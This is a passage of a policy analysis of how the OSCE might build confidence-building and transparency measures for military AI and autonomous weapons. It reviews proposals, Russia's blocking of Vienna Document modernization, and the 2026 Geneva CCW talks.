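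This is persuasive for deployments. A neighbouring state can often see where the drones fly and whether they leave when the deploying state said they would. An unexplained increase in drones would be a warning whatever software they ran.

The failures that Miotto worries could cause accidents, such as navigation errors and misidentified targets, come from the software. How threatening a weapon is can also depend on its software. Jamming may stop a drone that needs a radio link to its operator, but not one that can find its target alone, and the two can look identical from the outside.

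He limits his study to AI in weapons and equipment that the Vienna Document already covers, such as tanks and combat aircraft, but his main example is a surveillance drone, which does not clearly fit any of the document's categories. A state could still report an incident involving such a drone, but it might not have to demonstrate the drone itself.

Egel and Favaro both want states to explain whether a human operator must approve an attack or can only override it. This would tell neighbouring states much more than a list of vehicles, and states could do so without revealing the code. Their neighbours would still have to trust that the explanation was accurate.

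Rules that apply to weapons regardless of their software are easier to check. If two states agreed to keep all drones, autonomous or not, ten kilometres from their border, each could use radar and cameras to check that the other complied. Favaro raises the more ambitious idea of zones free of AI weapons, and asks how states could enforce one where verification is impossible. To enforce such a zone, states would first have to distinguish weapons that use AI from those that don't.

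### How far the cyber measures are a precedent

Miotto's precedent is a set of sixteen voluntary cyber security measures that the OSCE adopted between 2013 and 2016. The measures include exchanging information on national cyber doctrines and strategies and reporting vulnerabilities. The first two, reproduced in Digital Watch's *OSCE confidence-building measures to reduce the risks of conflict*, both contain the phrase "on a voluntary basis".

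The precedent shows that the participating States can agree on measures for a technology that inspectors cannot count. They adopted a separate set of measures without amending the Vienna Document. Egel is also encouraged that they agreed when the United States and Russia were already at odds. States expanded the set in 2016, two years after Russia annexed Crimea. But agreement is harder now, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

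The cyber measures are a better model for exchanging information than for verifying it. Miotto cites research suggesting that even rivals may share information about their cyber doctrines and how they organize their cyber forces, but are unlikely to let each other watch cyber exercises. He calls the OSCE's measures a success because states adopted them, but gives no figures on how often states use them. Without such figures, the precedent is weak evidence of how many states would report on AI.

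Miotto thinks demonstrations are more realistic for AI-equipped weapons than for cyber weapons, because the owner of an armoured vehicle with AI navigation can let foreign officers watch it avoid obstacles without showing them how it does so. At the OSCE's Security Chat in 2021, the physicist Jürgen Altmann said that cyber weapons are less tangible than tanks or aircraft and need more secrecy, according to the OSCE.

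### Earlier and more recent proposals

Egel's proposal is more demanding than Miotto's. It covers partially autonomous weapons, in which people can still intervene, such as armed drones and some air defences. Each state would list the types it has, describe what each type does by itself and what people control, explain its doctrine, and host visits to training or demonstrations. States could add these measures to the Vienna Document or adopt them separately, as they did with the cyber measures.

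This approach avoids the dispute over where full autonomy begins, which has slowed the Geneva expert group, and covers weapons that armies already have. The register could become unwieldy, though. A 2017 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which Egel cites, found 381 types of autonomous weapons system in open sources alone. The visits are meant to confirm what states report, but a visitor would see only how a weapon worked that day. Egel also expected states to accept an addition to the Vienna Document, which now looks optimistic.

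In *Commitment to Control Weaponised Artificial Intelligence*, Nadibaidze (2022) proposes that states begin with a political declaration that commits them to the principle of human control over the use of force and defines what such control means. The declaration could form part of the Vienna Document or come from a new OSCE working group, and would not need a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

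The difficulty is then how to define human control. Nadibaidze shows that France, Russia and the United Kingdom all supported human control but defined autonomy differently. France, for example, ruled out only "fully" autonomous weapons, and the British definition covered only systems that understand "higher-level intent". The paper also concedes that there is no way to verify how much control people have over such weapons. States could hold each other to the standard set in a declaration, but a worried neighbour could not check whether they were meeting it.

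In a memo published the same month, January 2022, Favaro recommends a voluntary exchange on autonomous systems much like Egel's, and additional crisis channels for technologies that could make a conflict escalate quickly. Favaro also asks whether AI-enabled systems could carry something like a "nutritional label" that lists what is in them. Such a label would be harder to verify than a food label because no test for military AI is as reliable as laboratory testing of food. Favaro suggests that like-minded states go ahead until Russia engages differently. They could gain experience that way, but these states are the least likely to mistake each other's drones for an attack.

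The most modest proposal comes from Russia. *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov, 2019), written for the PIR Center, suggests adding a workshop on military technology to the document, modelled on the doctrine seminar. Participants could eventually discuss transparency about weapons that the document does not name, such as surveillance and combat drones. The paper leaves LAWS to the UN. The workshop would require no disclosure, so it would be easier to accept than a register but much less informative. It would still give technical experts a regular place on the agenda, whereas their place in a Security Dialogue depends on the topic the chair chooses.

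Later proposals pay more attention to technology as a tool for observers. Graef suggests that exercise hosts could show observers live video from small drones, which would give them a fuller picture without letting them into sensitive sites. Graef also recommends discussing how drones affect military doctrine at the seminar then due in early 2026, and wants states to start working out which weapons belong in which category. Allies could begin that work among themselves, and any future drone threshold would depend on it.

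Governments have been less specific. In May 2026 the United States told the Forum that modernizing the Vienna Document would include discussing which emerging technologies to add "when the time is right", but it did not name any (U.S. Mission to the OSCE, *U.S. Statement for the Forum for Security Co-operation*, 2026). It also said that the document still served its purpose for conventional forces and that these forces remained central to modern warfare.

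The American delegation praised Norway's work as chair of the Structured Dialogue, an informal OSCE working group on security. Egel had suggested negotiating measures on autonomous weapons in this group. As chair, Norway has commissioned expert studies of military exercises and verification technology. In the *ASRC Norwegian National Statement* (2026), delivered in June, Norway's ambassador described a shift in arms control "from verifying numbers to managing danger". Miotto's incident reports would suit that approach better than Egel's register. The ambassador expected technology to provide new ways to observe and verify, but warned that more data would not necessarily lead to better decisions.

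## How consensus and the war in Ukraine block agreement

Russia was refusing to update the Vienna Document several years before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The invasion damaged the existing measures, and delegations in Vienna have since argued over how to run the Forum. A proposal on military AI would therefore be hard to adopt even if no state objected to its content.

### The failed attempts to update the Vienna Document

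Drones have been part of the debate about modernizing the Vienna Document for almost a decade. On 1 February 2017, with Romania in the chair, the Forum discussed the many proposals that states had put forward. The OSCE's *Progress on modernizing the Vienna Document vital to making the agreement effective* (2017) argues that the thresholds for announcing exercises needed to come down because armies had acquired new capabilities, including drones, and smaller forces had become more powerful. It adds that experience had revealed gaps in the document, such as the lack of a mechanism to investigate the facts after a hazardous military incident.

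Such a mechanism would have helped with the stray drone in Miotto's example. Investigators with access to both sides could compare the two states' radar records and question the crew, though they would still struggle to establish why the software had failed.

Romania's ambassador spoke that day of "a new horizon of hope", but the hope did not last. In 2019 Germany and 33 co-sponsors submitted a modernization package. These 34 States included all NATO members, Sweden, Finland, Georgia and Ukraine, and made up well over half of the 57 participating States. Russia rejected the package "categorically", according to the German Federal Foreign Office, which blames Russia for the lack of any scheduled update since 2016.

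The German account gives none of Russia's reasons. Russia argued in those years that extending transparency was pointless while NATO pursued military containment against it and refused to restore normal military co-operation. It may also have seen the bargain as uneven, because lower thresholds would have exposed more exercises in European Russia, while American forces at home would have stayed outside the area the document covers.

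Russia still puts the wider conflict first. In *Statement by Mr. Oleg Bushuev*, Bushuev (2025), the deputy head of Russia's delegation, blamed the war partly on NATO's eastward expansion. He recalled that in late 2021 Russia had offered the United States and NATO treaties on security guarantees, one of which would have kept Ukraine out of the alliance.

The Western states wanted to improve the Vienna Document because relations were bad and armies were more likely to misread each other, while Russia wanted relations to improve first. Better-drafted proposals on drones or AI would not settle that disagreement.

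The OSCE's Secretary General would like states to try again. In *Secretary General Feridun H. Sinirlioğlu's Speech* (Sinirlioğlu, 2026), he told a joint meeting of the Forum and the Permanent Council on 25 February that AI, quantum computing and biological weapons might prove as destructive as modern strategic delivery systems. He called for the modernization and "more systematic use" of the Vienna Document but suggested no particular measure for AI.

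### What the war did to the existing measures

The risk reduction mechanism faced its hardest test in the weeks before the invasion. On 26 January 2022 Russia voluntarily briefed the Forum on its joint exercise with Belarus and said it was below the thresholds. Russia had suspended its implementation of the Vienna Document that month, citing the pandemic, so other states could not count on inspections to see what its troops near Ukraine were doing. On 2 February it dismissed concerns about an imminent invasion as "hysteria".

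Other states triggered the mechanism and called the meetings it provides for. According to the UK government, Russia missed all of them. During a joint meeting of the Forum and the Permanent Council, Russia sent a written notification accusing Ukraine of diverting attention from an "armed solution" of what Russia called an internal Ukrainian conflict. The full-scale invasion began on 24 February.

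The United Kingdom is one of Ukraine's main supporters, but much of its account consists of Russia's own statements to the Forum, with their dates. The mechanism brought the other states together but could not make Russia attend. Russia's absence still had some value as a warning, because a state with a harmless explanation for a build-up has good reason to attend and give it.

According to the German account, Russia permanently stopped implementing the document in March 2022. Other states can therefore no longer rely on the document for annual figures on Russia's forces, notice of its exercises or access for inspectors. Armenia and Azerbaijan apply the document only to a limited extent because of the conflict between them. Germany reported in December 2025 that states elsewhere still carry out many measures, some bilaterally.

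There are signs of the same activity in 2026. *1131st Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2026), the journal for 18 March, shows that the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre spoke about workshops on information exchange that week. France also briefed the Forum on ORION 2026, an exercise from 8 February to 30 April. Neither item proves that inspections continued into 2026, but nothing suggests that the states still applying the document had stopped them.

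The yearly review has also suffered. In July 2025 Bushuev asked the Forum to start discussing whether to hold the Annual Implementation Assessment Meeting, and complained that the Conflict Prevention Centre had given no satisfactory answer for several years about the missing annual meetings. His insistence on a review is odd, because his country has abandoned the Vienna Document. But the complaint matters for military AI, because this is one of the meetings at which states could question each other's AI doctrine or discuss an accident. Without it, proposals to do so lose their most obvious venue.

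### The dispute over how to run the Forum

Other states besides Russia also withhold consent. Bushuev said that "anonymous delegations" had blocked the annual meeting on the Code of Conduct for four years, and he blamed NATO countries and Ukraine. He cited a 2011 Forum decision that requires states to review the Code every year.

In February 2025, the EU used the Code to connect military AI with the Forum's work. The Code's annual review would be a natural place to ask how states keep control of autonomous weapons. Russia might resist that too, since Bushuev objected to an "over-broad understanding" of the Code and complained that other states had stretched it to cover children in armed conflict. However, the Code's text supports the EU's argument about AI better than it supports that extension.

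Delegations also disagree about what the chair may do. On 18 March 2026, the French chair, Ambassador Benhabylès-Foeth, congratulated the Conflict Prevention Centre on its 35th anniversary before the meeting turned to its agenda. Russia joined in the congratulations and also asked her to attach to the journal a complaint about her conduct.

The complaint concerned a recent joint meeting with the Permanent Council, whose outcome Russia called "highly unsatisfactory". Russia said the chair is "a technical moderator, not a political referee", and must act on behalf of all 57 states. In its view, the chair has no authority to judge their statements politically or silence those who disagree. Russia did not say which remarks or rulings it meant, and the journal lists no French reply, so outsiders cannot tell whether the complaint was fair. Bushuev had praised another Western chair, Estonia, for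 its professionalism and for letting every state speak.

Under the rules, the chair co-ordinates business on behalf of the Forum, but what this means is open to argument. Spain was able to hold its dialogue on military technology because the chair picks the topic. If a chair could pick only topics that every state welcomed, Russia could keep military AI off the programme without objecting at a meeting. Russia did not go that far in March 2026, although it had warned a year earlier that the subject would not gain consensus again.

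The United Kingdom has instead used the Forum to put specific questions to Russia. After incursions into NATO airspace in the summer of 2025, it asked who was responsible, what Russia had intended if the incidents were deliberate, and how Russia would prevent more of them. It was still waiting for answers on 18 February 2026, when it asked what Russia was prepared to do within the OSCE to make large or prolonged military activities more transparent, and offered the Russian delegation time to consult Moscow.

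A state would ask much the same questions about an AI-navigated drone that had crossed its border. It could ask them at the Forum in front of all the other states, though there would be no deadline for a reply. The Vienna Document sets a deadline for explaining unusual military activity, but Russia no longer applies the document.

### Military AI in other OSCE meetings

States and experts have also raised the subject in other parts of the OSCE. Of the venues below, only the Ministerial Council can adopt decisions for the participating States.

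| Venue | What it can decide | How military AI came up |
|---|---|---|
| Asian Partners for Co-operation Group | Nothing binding; states and partner countries exchange views | The main topic of a meeting in November 2024 |
| Structured Dialogue | Nothing binding; it is an informal working group | Indirectly, through work on exercises and verification technology |
| Parliamentary Assembly | Recommendations to governments | A resolution on AI governance and a warning about hybrid threats in July 2026 |
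| Swiss technology conference, Geneva | Nothing binding; the OSCE chair hosts a discussion | The United Kingdom spoke about AI and escalation in May 2026 |
| Annual Security Review Conference | Nothing binding; states review security issues | Indirectly, when Norway spoke about technology for verification in June 2026 |
| Ministerial Council | Decisions for the whole OSCE, by consensus | No reported decision on it in December 2026 |

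The meeting with the Asian partners, a group that includes Japan, South Korea and Australia, dealt with military AI most directly. On 11 November 2024, North Macedonia and South Korea held a session on that year's Seoul summit, one of the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. According to the OSCE's *Responsible use of AI in the military domain*, officials from South Korea and the Netherlands presented the summit's results, and specialists from Germany's defence ministry, Austria's foreign ministry and an Australian army research centre discussed legal and ethical questions. Three months later, Russia told the Forum that a discussion of responsible use had no relevance there.

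More than 140 people later attended a conference with the Asian partners on emerging technologies, including AI and autonomous systems. The OSCE's *Navigating risks and harnessing potential* reports broad support for transparency and responsible innovation. Such principles are easier to agree on at a conference that does not have to turn them into obligations.

The Structured Dialogue comes closer to the Forum's own work, and Egel had hoped that states would negotiate measures on autonomous weapons there. Norway, as chair, revived it partly through small groups. Bushuev said in July 2025 that Russia would not take part in these groups or recognize their results, because ministers had set up the dialogue in Hamburg in 2016 for all 57 states. The groups can still do useful technical work without Russia.

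Parliamentarians from the participating States met in The Hague in July 2026 and adopted a main declaration and a resolution on strengthening co-operation on AI governance in the OSCE region, both of which governments may ignore. In the declaration, published in the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Déclaration de La Haye et résolutions adoptées par l’Assemblée parlementaire de l’OSCE* (2026), they warn that AI can automate cyberattacks, amplify disinformation and create new weaknesses in critical infrastructure and strategic systems. This passage treats AI as a means of hybrid attack and does not discuss autonomous weapons. Elsewhere in the declaration, they also express concern about the weakening of arms control.

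Switzerland, which chaired the OSCE in 2026, held a conference on technology in May, "Anticipating Technologies – for a safe and humane future". In her *UK statement to the Swiss OSCE Chairpersonship Conference*, the British tech envoy Sarah Spencer said that new technologies were increasing the risk of escalation and the risks to strategic stability. She said the OSCE had a "unique role" in fostering dialogue about them. Her examples for AI were early warning in humanitarian crises and misinformation, and she proposed no military measure. The Annual Security Review Conference in June had a broader agenda, which the OSCE (2026) described as current security challenges across its area.

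The OSCE's survival dominated the foreign ministers' meeting in Lugano on 3 and 4 December, which could have given the Forum a new task. States could not agree on who should chair the organization in 2027. Switzerland had proposed choosing the chairs for the next three years at once, and Armenia, Azerbaijan, Austria and Norway had offered to serve, according to La Télé's *Conseil ministériel de l’OSCE* (2026). Switzerland said that a large majority supported the plan, but a majority is not enough under the consensus rule. The American and Russian foreign ministers did not attend, according to Noovo Info's *L’OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence* (2026).

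Alexandre Fasel, a senior Swiss diplomat, warned at the close of the summit that without a chair there would be no Permanent Council, no committee meetings and no decisions. Talks were due to resume in Vienna the following week, according to *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country* (Ziegler, 2026). The Forum has its own rotating chair, so it could presumably keep meeting in January, but not jointly with the Permanent Council.

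The OSCE can still reach consensus. In 2025 its Ministerial Council closed the Minsk Process, the organization's long effort to mediate between Armenia and Azerbaijan (OSCE, 2025). Both countries had asked for this, and other states had little reason to keep the process going. On military AI, there is no small group of states whose agreement would satisfy the rest.

### What Geneva produced in 2026

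Russia wants states to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The United Kingdom also called the CCW "uniquely suited" to this work in September 2026, so Russia's preference is less unusual than its dispute with the EU might suggest.

The Geneva expert group had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This let states work on the content of possible rules without first deciding whether the rules would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

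Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system for the purposes of the CCW, confirm that humanitarian law applies, require human judgement and control, and list ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. They also require that people be able to understand how a system will be used and what effects to expect, and they include provisions on responsibility.

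This was progress. In February 2025 Russia had told the Forum that states first needed to agree on what AI weapons were. Nineteen months later it welcomed a report containing an agreed description of LAWS. Austria was less satisfied, saying that a few delegations had demanded major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia still saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

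The CCW's Seventh Review Conference then had to decide what to do with the elements. It opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Many states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through the week, 98 states favoured binding rules, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention has 128 parties, but it too works by consensus.

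*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the text through the last night of the talks. Løvold favours a treaty and openly criticises both countries, but the successive drafts show how the majority gave way. A proposed "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, and then one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, states considered negotiating an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions", "restrictions" and "negotiate". Its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

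By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" in the text, and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia, because both had worked to weaken the text.

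The outcome weakens Russia's case for leaving the matter to Geneva, since its warning about duplication would be more convincing if it were willing to negotiate there. The Geneva talks also concern how armies design, use and answer for autonomous weapons. None of the elements In den Bosch described would require a state to announce a drone exercise or explain a stray drone to its neighbour, and the Forum exists to negotiate measures of that kind.
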